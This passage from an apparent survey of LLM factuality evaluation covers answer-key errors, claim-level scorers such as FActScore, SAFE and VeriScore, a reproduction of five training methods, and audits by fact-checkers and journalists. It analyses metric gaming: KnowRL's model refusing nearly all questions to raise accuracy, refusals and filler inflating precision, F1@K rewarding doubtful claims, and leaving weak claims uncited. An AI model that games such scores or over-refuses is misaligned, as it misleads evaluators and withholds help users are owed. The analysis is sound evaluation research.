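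Rankings can stay the same after such large corrections because a wrong answer in the key usually lowers every model's score. Suppose no model can match the key on the faulty 42% of problems, and two models solve 80% and 60% of the sound ones. They will score about 46% and 35%. Both scores are far too low and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, but the order is right.

This works especially well in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to arrive at a particular wrong number by accident. It is less certain for factual questions, because a wrong date in the key may come from a popular website. A model that learned from that website will get credit for repeating the error, while a better-informed model will lose a point. The stable FrontierMath rankings are therefore only limited evidence that SimpleQA rankings would stay the same after a similar correction.

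How an audit finds faults, and who can see the answer key, can also affect the ranking. A language model that reviews a key is more likely to flag answers it disagrees with, which could favor that model and related ones. Epoch followed its AI-assisted review with a thorough human one, which reduces this risk. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. This access puts OpenAI in a better position than its competitors to notice when an error in the key has lowered one of its models' scores.

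Close rankings are the most vulnerable to errors in the answer key. The hardest tier of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, so a single wrong key can change a model's score by 2.3 percentage points. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a benchmark for writing database queries, in which correcting the questions and reference answers could change the ranking of the methods tested. In the medical study, 60 of the 445 questions that separated the four leading models had suspect keys, enough to reverse a narrow lead if the errors favored one model.

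## Scoring long answers claim by claim

An answer key works only when a benchmark's makers can write down the right answer in advance. They cannot do that for a request like "Tell me a bio of Mindy Smith", because two accurate biographies of the singer might have only half their facts in common. For long answers, evaluators usually list the claims in the model's answer and look for evidence for each one.

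### From an answer to a list of labels

Suppose a model's biography of Carrie Underwood contains this passage: "In 2018 she released *Cry Pretty*, a deeply moving album. The RIAA, which is based in Washington, certified it Gold that October." A language model prompted for this task splits the passage into single claims. The same model or another one then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "certified it Gold that October" becomes "The RIAA certified *Cry Pretty* Gold in October 2018", because a web search for the original words would find nothing useful.

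The claim that the album is deeply moving does not belong in the score because no evidence could settle it. Other claims are easy to check but irrelevant to the question, such as the location of the RIAA's offices in an answer about Underwood. Evaluation methods differ on whether to count irrelevant claims.

For each remaining claim, the program retrieves evidence from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search. A grader model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and a formula combines the labels into a score. If the search finds no evidence for a true claim, that claim usually gets the same label as a false one.

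### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern for later methods with *FActScore* (2023), which they applied to biographies written by language models. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculated the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. A model's FActScore is the average share across all the requests it responds to. Refusals are excluded, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. It can also raise its score by writing only a few safe sentences. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the score measures precision (how much of what the model wrote is supported) but not recall (how much of what it should have written it included).

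The method also rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states explicitly: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every fact matters equally. The last is the hardest to accept, because a biography loses no more for getting its subject's nationality wrong than for getting the month of a minor award wrong.

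In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the approach beyond biographies. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which reviews these methods, SAFE adds a step that rewrites claims to resolve vague references such as "it" and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE also replaces the fixed knowledge source with Google. For each claim, a model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

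VeriScore, also from 2024, dropped the relevance check and the rewriting step. Its developers, Song, Kim and Iyyer, argued that SAFE's relevance check was discarding many verifiable claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and reads the surrounding sentences while doing so, which makes a separate rewriting step unnecessary. In the example above, it would skip "deeply moving" but would probably keep the RIAA's address.

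### How often the labels match human ones

SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine displays, not the full pages. Snippets are often enough to check a fact that appears in an encyclopedia, but not a detail in a table inside a research paper. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on this harder material in *HalluHard*. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 cited claims from ten answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with the students' consensus 94.0% of the time on whether the cited source was real, but only 81.8% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on the first question and 92.5% on the second.

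With so few claims, the 81.8% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and probably more, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. SAFE was also not designed to check citations, so its agreement with people on ordinary encyclopedia facts could well be higher.

Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore in a similar way. Two of them labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels, using up to ten web search results for each claim. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labeled. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same label 84% of the time. This figure makes VeriScore look slightly better than it is because it leaves out the claims that people found hard.

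Most of VeriScore's errors were rejections of supported claims. The annotators confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A small Llama model in the same study wrote biographies with an average of 27.6 claims, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0, or 43%. If the audit's error rates held for these biographies, people would find support for about 17 claims, or 62%. The audit sample was not representative enough for an exact correction, but a low VeriScore precision does not mean that all the rejected claims are false.

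### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

A score that measures only precision favors short answers. To prevent this, evaluators combine it with a measure of how much the answer contains. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

precision = S / T

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that would make an answer complete. The evaluator has to choose K because nobody can count every true claim about Carrie Underwood. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and SimpleQA's F-score is also a harmonic mean of two measures.

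Suppose an answer has 40 claims and 30 of them are supported, so its precision is 0.75. Its recall depends on K, the number of supported claims the reader is assumed to want. If K is 64, recall is 30/64, or 0.47, and F1 is 0.58. If K is 20, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86, even though the answer and its labels are the same.

This assumption can also change which of two answers scores higher. A shorter answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90. At K = 64 it scores 0.43, below the longer answer's 0.58, but at K = 20 it scores 0.90 and ranks first. Both rankings are reasonable, because someone who wants a paragraph about a singer should prefer the short answer, while someone writing a long profile who will check the facts might prefer the longer one.

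K also affects the incentive to guess. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (K + T). This has the same form as the SimpleQA F-score, so another claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 64, the 40-claim answer would gain from any extra claim with more than a 29% chance of being supported. At K = 20, the answer already has full recall, so another claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision, about 75%. Training a model on F1@64 therefore rewards it for including many doubtful claims.

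Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models make. They rarely set it by asking readers how much detail they want.

The averaging method can also change a score. The Llama model's 12.0 accepted claims out of 27.6 come to 43%, but its reported precision is 35%. The reported figure averages the precision of each biography, so a short, poorly supported biography counts as much as a long, well-supported one.

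### Five training methods under one evaluation

Developers use these scores to decide whether a training method has made a model more factual. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods. The original papers had used different base models, training data, test questions, graders and formulas, so nobody could tell which method worked best. Amatya and colleagues repeated each experiment as closely as they could, then applied each of the five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and scored the results with the same evaluation.

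None of the five sets of published results reproduced in full. FLAME, for example, trains a model on its own answers to factual questions, so that it does not learn to repeat facts it never knew, and then favors answers with higher precision. In the reproduction, it beat ordinary training on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6. FLAME also reported that the method made the model no less helpful, with a win rate of 51.2% against the ordinary version, but the win rate in the reproduction was 37.7%.

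FactAlign trains models on whole answers and single sentences scored by SAFE. The version its developers released beat its base model by 2.7 points on F1@100. The version Amatya and colleagues trained lost 2.6 points, whereas the original paper reported a gain of 24.8. Amatya and colleagues had left out some general training data. The original developers also saw a small loss without that data, so the published gain may depend more on the data than on the method.

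FactGRPO rewards a model for the share of its claims that are supported, and reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. In the reproduction, which used about a tenth of the original training, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. FAITH estimates whether the model can answer a question correctly, adds the estimate to the prompt, and rewards the model for declining when it cannot. The reproduced model gained 0.3 points on average, against 1.2 in the comparable published experiment, and almost never declined.

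The fifth method, KnowRL, appeared to reproduce well on a measure of accuracy that leaves out the questions a model declines. Its developers reported that this accuracy rose from 1.92% to 4.56% on SimpleQA, and Amatya and colleagues found a rise from 2.00% to 5.71% when they tested the released model on 500 of the questions. In their test, however, the KnowRL model gave fewer correct answers than the original model, which declined 10.2% of the questions and answered 9 of the other 449 correctly. The KnowRL model declined 93.0% and answered 2 of the other 35 correctly.

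This behavior is unsurprising given KnowRL's training reward, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns 3p − 1 points on average, which beats refusing only when p is above two-thirds. A model that gets about 2% of SimpleQA questions right therefore earns more by refusing nearly all of them. Refusing may be right when the model knows so little, but the published figure makes this increase in caution look like a gain in knowledge.

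### Results on the common benchmark

For the shared comparison, the models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. They also wrote long answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 general instructions from Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore checked the long ones. The table gives the results for biographies, and its last two columns count only the claims that a language model judged relevant to the request.

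| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers are extremely short. Its training answers were only a few words long, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Its precision on relevant claims is significantly higher than the base model's, which shows that precision can be badly misleading when reported without the number of claims.

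The other exception is FactGRPO's F1@20 on relevant claims, which is 0.017 higher than the base model's. This difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with the published improvement, and it stops being significant if K is 23 instead of 20. Amatya and colleagues found no other significant improvement on any of the four tests. FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA and FactGRPO lost about 18, while the other three methods stayed within 2 points of the base model.

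FLAME's results follow the same pattern as KnowRL's, on a smaller scale. Its accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it also abstained more often, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

These results are good evidence that the published gains are hard to recover, but weaker evidence that the methods do not work. Amatya and colleagues used one small base model, trained it once with each method, and adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, compared with roughly 3,700 in the original. They substituted their own components where the original developers had not released theirs, and only one of the five original teams had answered their questions by the time of publication.

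The shared comparison put FLAME at a particular disadvantage. The method's central idea is to train a model on its own answers, but here the training texts came from people and from a different model, Llama 2 70B. A fairer test would have used new texts generated by Llama 3.1 8B.

### Evaluation choices that moved the scores more

None of the methods improved the scores much, but several choices in the evaluation did change them. One is whether to count irrelevant claims. When a FactGRPO model did not recognize the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote about garden designers in general, saying for example that they consider the climate and the soil type. This is true but gives no information about Suarez. The answer still received a factuality reward of 0.93, on a scale with a maximum just below 1.

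Such filler appeared in 36% to 46% of the biographies from every method that wrote at length. VeriScore also counted near-duplicates separately, such as two statements that a woman was a community leader, which differed only by a typo. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The true effect is probably smaller, because annotators in the human audit confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Song and colleagues therefore had reason to object to SAFE's relevance check, but omitting it lets irrelevant claims inflate precision.

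The source of evidence had an even larger effect. Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies again, using each subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length, including the base model, which fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the base model to just above it, as they do in the table when only relevant claims count. A likely reason is that an article about Diego Suarez does not explain what garden designers do, so much of the filler no longer counts as supported.

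The researchers recalculated F1@K for the same biographies, using values of K that came from different groups of models. The base model's score fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29, but all six models kept the same rank at every value of K they tried.

When Amatya and colleagues regraded the short answers with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead of GPT-4o, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed. Many of the changes canceled out, so the accuracies rose by only 2 to 6 points, but that was enough to put FLAME ahead of FactAlign, which had been first. On SimpleQA, no model's accuracy moved by more than half a point, probably because a date or a name leaves a grader less to interpret than a sentence about a common misconception. The rankings on SimpleQA are therefore likely to be less sensitive to the choice of grader.

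Even with all of these choices fixed, the scores are noisy. Across two runs, VeriScore produced the same list of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In the FactAlign experiment, scoring one model twice on 64 questions gave results 1.5 points apart, more than half of the released version's apparent gain. That experiment also used a question set that its developers had regenerated in 2026, and the new questions shifted an unchanged model's score by about 19 points.

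Amatya and colleagues conclude that the evidence source, K and the grader each moved the results more than any method did. This is true of the improvements but not of the damage, because no change of grader or K affected a score as much as FAITH's three-word biographies did. A careful evaluation can still detect a method that ruins a model, but it cannot reliably detect a gain of one or two points, at least with 8-billion-parameter models and a few hundred questions.

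### The same facts in short and long answers

Short-answer tests are cheaper and more stable, and they would be more useful if they also predicted how accurate a model's long answers are. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether they do in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them popular and half obscure, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write five factual questions about each. Sixteen open-weight models answered each question on its own and then answered all five in response to a single longer query. The researchers graded both versions against the same reference answers using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

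Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions. For 73% to 78% of the facts, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong. In most of the other cases, only the short answer was right, so the model could produce the fact but failed to do so when it also had to cover four others.

The agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds. A model with an accuracy of 45% on short questions and 40% on long ones would show about 51% agreement even if the two sets of results were unrelated. Agreement also does not mean that the two answers match. If the correct answer is 264 to 241 BCE, a short reply of "264 to 243 BCE" and a long one of "264 to 241 AD" count as agreement because both are wrong. Every model tested got more facts wrong both times than right both times.

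In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first of the five facts to 30.1% for the last. Errors also clustered. The next fact was right 24% of the time after three wrong ones in a row and 57% of the time after four right ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes.

Momentum may be part of the explanation, but clusters would appear without it. A model that has just given four correct facts is probably writing about a popular subject, so it likely knows the fifth fact too. The decline from the first fact to the last could have a similar cause if o3-mini tended to ask about the best-known facts first. The accuracy gap between short and long answers is more convincing evidence, because both kinds of answer are tested on the same facts.

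The models in this study had at most 12 billion parameters, so the gap may differ in size for today's leading models. The result is still a good reason not to treat a SimpleQA score as an estimate of how accurate a model's essays are. A model that knows a fact may leave it out or get it wrong in a longer text, and how often this happens can differ between models.

### Long conversations with citations

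HalluHard, the benchmark from Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The tested model must support its factual claims with citations in the text. Another language model then plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

Except in programming, the grader picks out each cited claim and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. Unlike SAFE, it opens the full text of web pages and PDFs, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts. It agreed with the two students on 87.9% of the judgments about support, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

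In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but OpenAI required answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the link led to a real paper on the right subject might have believed the claim.

HalluHard's hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either test. For programming, where a function can be defined elsewhere in the answer, it is the share of whole responses with at least one invented package, import or function call. The overall score averages these two kinds of rate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 53.8% and 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025.

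Most of the remaining errors were in what the models said about their sources. The table shows how often each test failed on the research questions.

| Model | Source not as described | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

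With search, nearly all of the sources were real, but GPT-5.2 still misreported about half of them. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, so the gap between the two models probably reflects which sources they chose as well as how carefully they read them. A model that cites an encyclopedia article it can read will do better on this test than one that cites the original study after seeing only a summary, even though a specialist might prefer the study.

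These rates differ from the share of statements that are false. In the legal questions, a claim fails if the cited source supports only part of it or if any detail of the citation is wrong, such as the year of a court decision, so a true statement with a slightly wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The grader extracts only claims that have citations, so a false statement without one is left out of the calculation. A model could improve its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited, although this would violate its instructions.

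Hallucination rates depend heavily on the subject and the standard of evidence. LongFact, the question set that accompanied SAFE, covers well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% on it, even without web access. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 87.3%. These rates don't conflict, because LongFact tests whether search results support what the model wrote about familiar subjects, while HalluHard tests whether the specific source the model cited, often an obscure paper, supports every detail.

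In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose with each turn. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer to a research question reappeared later. In the programming conversations, the rates fell, apparently because the requests moved from broad tasks to small fixes. So the difficulty of the follow-up questions may matter as much as the length of the conversation.

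The follow-up questions also make models harder to compare, because they depend on earlier answers. Each model faces a different second and third question, and a model that opens with a detailed, technical answer may get harder ones. Scores for the first turn alone would avoid this problem, because every model starts from the same set of questions.

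## People checking chatbots in use

People use chatbots in less controlled conditions than a benchmark provides. Many chatbots search the web, their makers update them often, and people ask about laws, prices and news that may have changed recently. To learn how reliable the answers are in these conditions, fact-checkers and journalists have asked chatbots questions and graded the answers, and OpenAI has checked answers to prompts like those its users send.

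### Full Fact's daily questions

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026. Its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked repeated replies to 22 questions by hand and wrote benchmark answers for comparison. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

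Factuality was one of five criteria. The others were transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. A chatbot can therefore lose marks without stating anything false, for example by leaving out its sources.

Many replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some replies presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In one case, a chatbot gave no coherent answer.

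SimpleQA could not have detected most of these failures, because OpenAI allowed only questions with a single answer that does not change. Suppose a working adult in England or Scotland asks whether they have to pay for a prescription. The answer depends on which country they live in. A SimpleQA question would have to name the country, but a real user may not think to mention it, so a good reply has to explain how the answer differs between the two.

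Full Fact's title refers to answers that changed from one day to the next. Such changes matter even if the average score stays the same. Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time. A steady one always answers the same 90 questions out of 100 correctly and misses the other 10. An erratic one has a 90% chance of being right each time it is asked any of the questions. Over a week of daily testing, the steady chatbot will give at least one wrong answer on 10 questions, and the erratic one on about 52 (1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52). Asking again would expose many of the erratic chatbot's mistakes but none of the steady one's.

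An answer can change because of randomness in the model's wording, different search results or an update by the developer. Someone who asks only once a day cannot tell these causes apart. JudgeSense sent identical prompts twice as a control, and the same method would help here. If ten replies on Sunday differ from each other as much as they differ from Monday's, chance alone could explain the change.

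Conventional benchmarks can also test consistency. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Daily testing can also catch a chatbot whose answers became wrong when a policy changed.

With only 22 questions, each is worth about 4.5 percentage points. Seventy days of replies give a much better picture of how a chatbot handles those questions, but not of how it would handle others. The report is therefore more useful for finding kinds of failure than for ranking chatbots.

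### Questions about false claims

Full Fact (2026) had published a different test in August. Over five months, it asked three of Google's Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. It recorded 39 major errors. Some models gave misinformation even after Full Fact had written about the claim, but some errors disappeared within days.

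Errors made before a fact check appears are a different kind of failure from those made afterwards, when a search could find the correction. Before then, a model may find little except the false claim itself and has to recognize that the evidence is limited.

Full Fact tested the models through their APIs, the interfaces that software developers use, and Google objected that this was not the same as testing its app. The objection is reasonable, because an API test can miss help that an ordinary user would get. For example, ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, while many API queries do not use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model.

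The 39 errors are also a count rather than a rate, so the total depends on how many claims Full Fact tested. They do not conflict with the better results on civic questions in October. Official pages explain voter ID rules, whereas a fake image may be only hours old when someone asks about it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, also selects questions about false claims. In January 2026, it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard (2025) had reported a rate of 35% in September 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. With ten claims, one that every chatbot repeats adds 10 percentage points to the rate. Because the claims come from current news, the fall from 35% to 28% could mean that the chatbots improved or that the claims were easier to recognize as false.

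### Journalists marking answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, professional journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

The journalists reviewed about 3,000 anonymized answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them, according to Particle News' *Global study finds AI assistants misstate news in nearly half of responses*. Serious sourcing errors appeared in 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies or outdated facts in 20%. One answer named Francis as the sitting pope months after his death.

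A "significant issue" is thus a much wider category than a false statement. The EBU report also covers altered quotes, opinion presented as fact, editorializing and missing context. More than half of the answers with a significant issue (at least 25 of the 45 percentage points) had no major inaccuracy. Yet TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reported that around 45% of responses "contain errors".

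How serious a problem must be to count matters as much as its category. In an earlier BBC study of 100 questions, covered by the technology news site DIGIT, journalists found significant issues in 51% of answers and at least some issue in 91%. A headline could use either number to report how often chatbots get the news wrong.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. The study found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36% contained a factual error, an even larger gap.

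The EBU's overall figure also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant issues in about three-quarters of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Charles, in *Largest Study Of Its Kind Finds AI Assistants Get The News Wrong*, gives the rates for the other assistants as 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, each rate has a sampling margin of at least 3 points either way, so the study cannot show whether Copilot or ChatGPT did worse.

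Journalists are well placed to notice distorted quotes and missing context. They might also grade strictly, because their employers lose readers and reputation when a chatbot misattributes a story. Anonymizing the answers protects against favoring one assistant, but not against strictness toward all of them. The 45% would be easier to interpret if the same journalists had also marked human-written answers for comparison, without knowing who wrote them.

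### Checking answers to what ChatGPT users ask

Fact-checkers and broadcasters choose their own questions, so their results do not show how often an ordinary user receives a false answer. Developers can estimate this from their users' conversations. To evaluate GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A grader model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for major and minor errors.

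The table's results for these prompts come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the system card. The last column gives the share of SimpleQA questions that the same models answered incorrectly without web access. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, and the faster gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect on SimpleQA |
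|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 40% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 52% |

gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, so shorter answers explain little of its gain. They may explain more of the gain for gpt-5-main, which made 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o.

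The first two columns have similar values for gpt-5-thinking, but one is the share of claims that were wrong (4.5%) and the other is the share of responses that contained a major error (4.8%). If OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5% error rate imply about 7.5 claims per response, of which 0.34 are wrong. If those errors were spread at random, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Errors often cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be several times 4.8%.

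### How well the grader agreed with people

OpenAI had people independently judge claims extracted by the grader, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the grader tended to have identified more real errors than the people had. This is plausible, since a model can run many searches for a claim that a person might check quickly. But inspecting only disagreements misses errors that both the grader and the people overlooked, a limitation that also applies to OpenAI's check of the SimpleQA answer key.

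The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with a random sample of the claims behind the table. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so even if people had rejected every flag, that would explain only about half of the disagreements. People would also have had to call at least another 12% of the claims false after the grader had accepted them, which is unlikely given that the grader finds more errors than people do. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged or difficult claims, so the 75% does not show how far off the rates in the table are.

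Even a fairly good grader could distort such low rates. Suppose it misses 30% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. A model with a true error rate of 5% would have a measured rate of about 6.4%, and nearly half of its flagged claims would be true. A model with a true rate of 15% would have a measured rate of about 13%. The better model makes a third as many errors as the other but would appear to make about half as many. Such grading mistakes would make an improvement like the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking look smaller than it is.

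### From typical conversations to difficult ones

In later tests, OpenAI has moved away from typical use. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the August update, reports results on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts: ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and hard medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI cautions that the results do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use.

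A grader with web access again checked the responses. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had over 60% fewer on the high-stakes prompts and roughly 30% fewer on the others.

A test set built from earlier models' failures could favor a new model, as filtering a benchmark for difficulty can. The effect was probably small here, because both new models improved about as much on the fact-heavy conversations as on the flagged ones. The larger limitation is that users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may accept a fluent false answer, and that conversation will never enter the set.

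Flagged conversations have since become more prominent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) each list only one subsection under hallucinations, which covers cases that users flagged. Such a test shows whether OpenAI is fixing known problems, but it cannot replace an estimate from typical conversations.

### Why the rates differ from benchmark scores

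The 40% and 4.5% error rates for gpt-5-thinking can both be accurate. SimpleQA consists mostly of hard questions, while a normal conversation contains many easy claims. If 90% of claims are easy, with a 1% error rate, and the other 10% are as hard as SimpleQA, with a 40% error rate, the overall error rate is 4.9%. Someone who mostly asks about obscure facts would see a much higher rate.

Search lowers the rate further for questions that a web page can answer. It also creates new kinds of failure that a closed-book test can't detect. A chatbot can find an outdated page or misreport a good one. The sourcing problems that journalists found in the EBU study resemble the unsupported citations in HalluHard.

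The size of an improvement also varies with the test. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking gave about 13% fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA and made 65% fewer incorrect claims on user prompts. On public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI reports over 80% fewer errors both with and without browsing, so search alone cannot explain the difference between tests. A likely reason is that a model writing a long answer can leave out facts it is unsure of, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact.

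### What outsiders cannot repeat

Anyone with access to the same model can rerun SimpleQA, but a chatbot's past answer is harder to reproduce because the model, its instructions and the search results may all have changed. An evaluator who saves the replies can at least have other people mark them later. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity records the daily responses and plans to publish its results in full. If a fact changes over time, someone reviewing a saved answer months later still has to establish what was true on the day it was given.

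Outsiders have even less to work with when the prompts come from private conversations. They cannot draw another sample, check whether the original is representative or mark the same responses with a different grader. This matters when published rates change, as they did for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI first reported that 4.5% of the model's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In the later system card for GPT-5.2, the same model had rates of 1.1% and 7.3%, according to AIgazine, a news site. An update to the model could have contributed, but because the rates moved in opposite directions, a change in the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error is a more likely explanation.

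## Comparing scores across model generations

Developers usually present a new model's factuality score next to its predecessor's. Readers can safely take the difference as progress only if both scores come from the same questions, answer key, grader, instructions and formula. The revision history that Artificial Analysis publishes for AA-Omniscience shows how quickly these can change.

### AA-Omniscience from launch to version 1.1

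The table combines the launch announcement with Artificial Analysis's version history for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests that the company uses to rank models overall.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Launch with 6,000 questions, 600 of them public |
| January to June 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader |
| June 2026 | Accuracy and hallucination rate get separate weights in the Intelligence Index |
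| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna replaces Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the grader |
| October 2026 | Version 1.1, with 3,000 questions |

The first new grader was necessary because Google had deprecated the old one. The company chose the second new grader because it agreed strongly with human judgment. Each new grader makes a new version of the benchmark, so "version 1" covers at least three versions.

In its August announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) called the effect of the second change small. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. But these figures don't show how much AA-Omniscience scores changed, because the same update changed three other tests and AA-Omniscience accuracy then made up only 8% of the Index. A 10-point shift in accuracy would have moved the Index by only 0.8 points. The company updated all the results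 on its site, so they remained comparable with one another, but a score copied from the site in July may no longer match.

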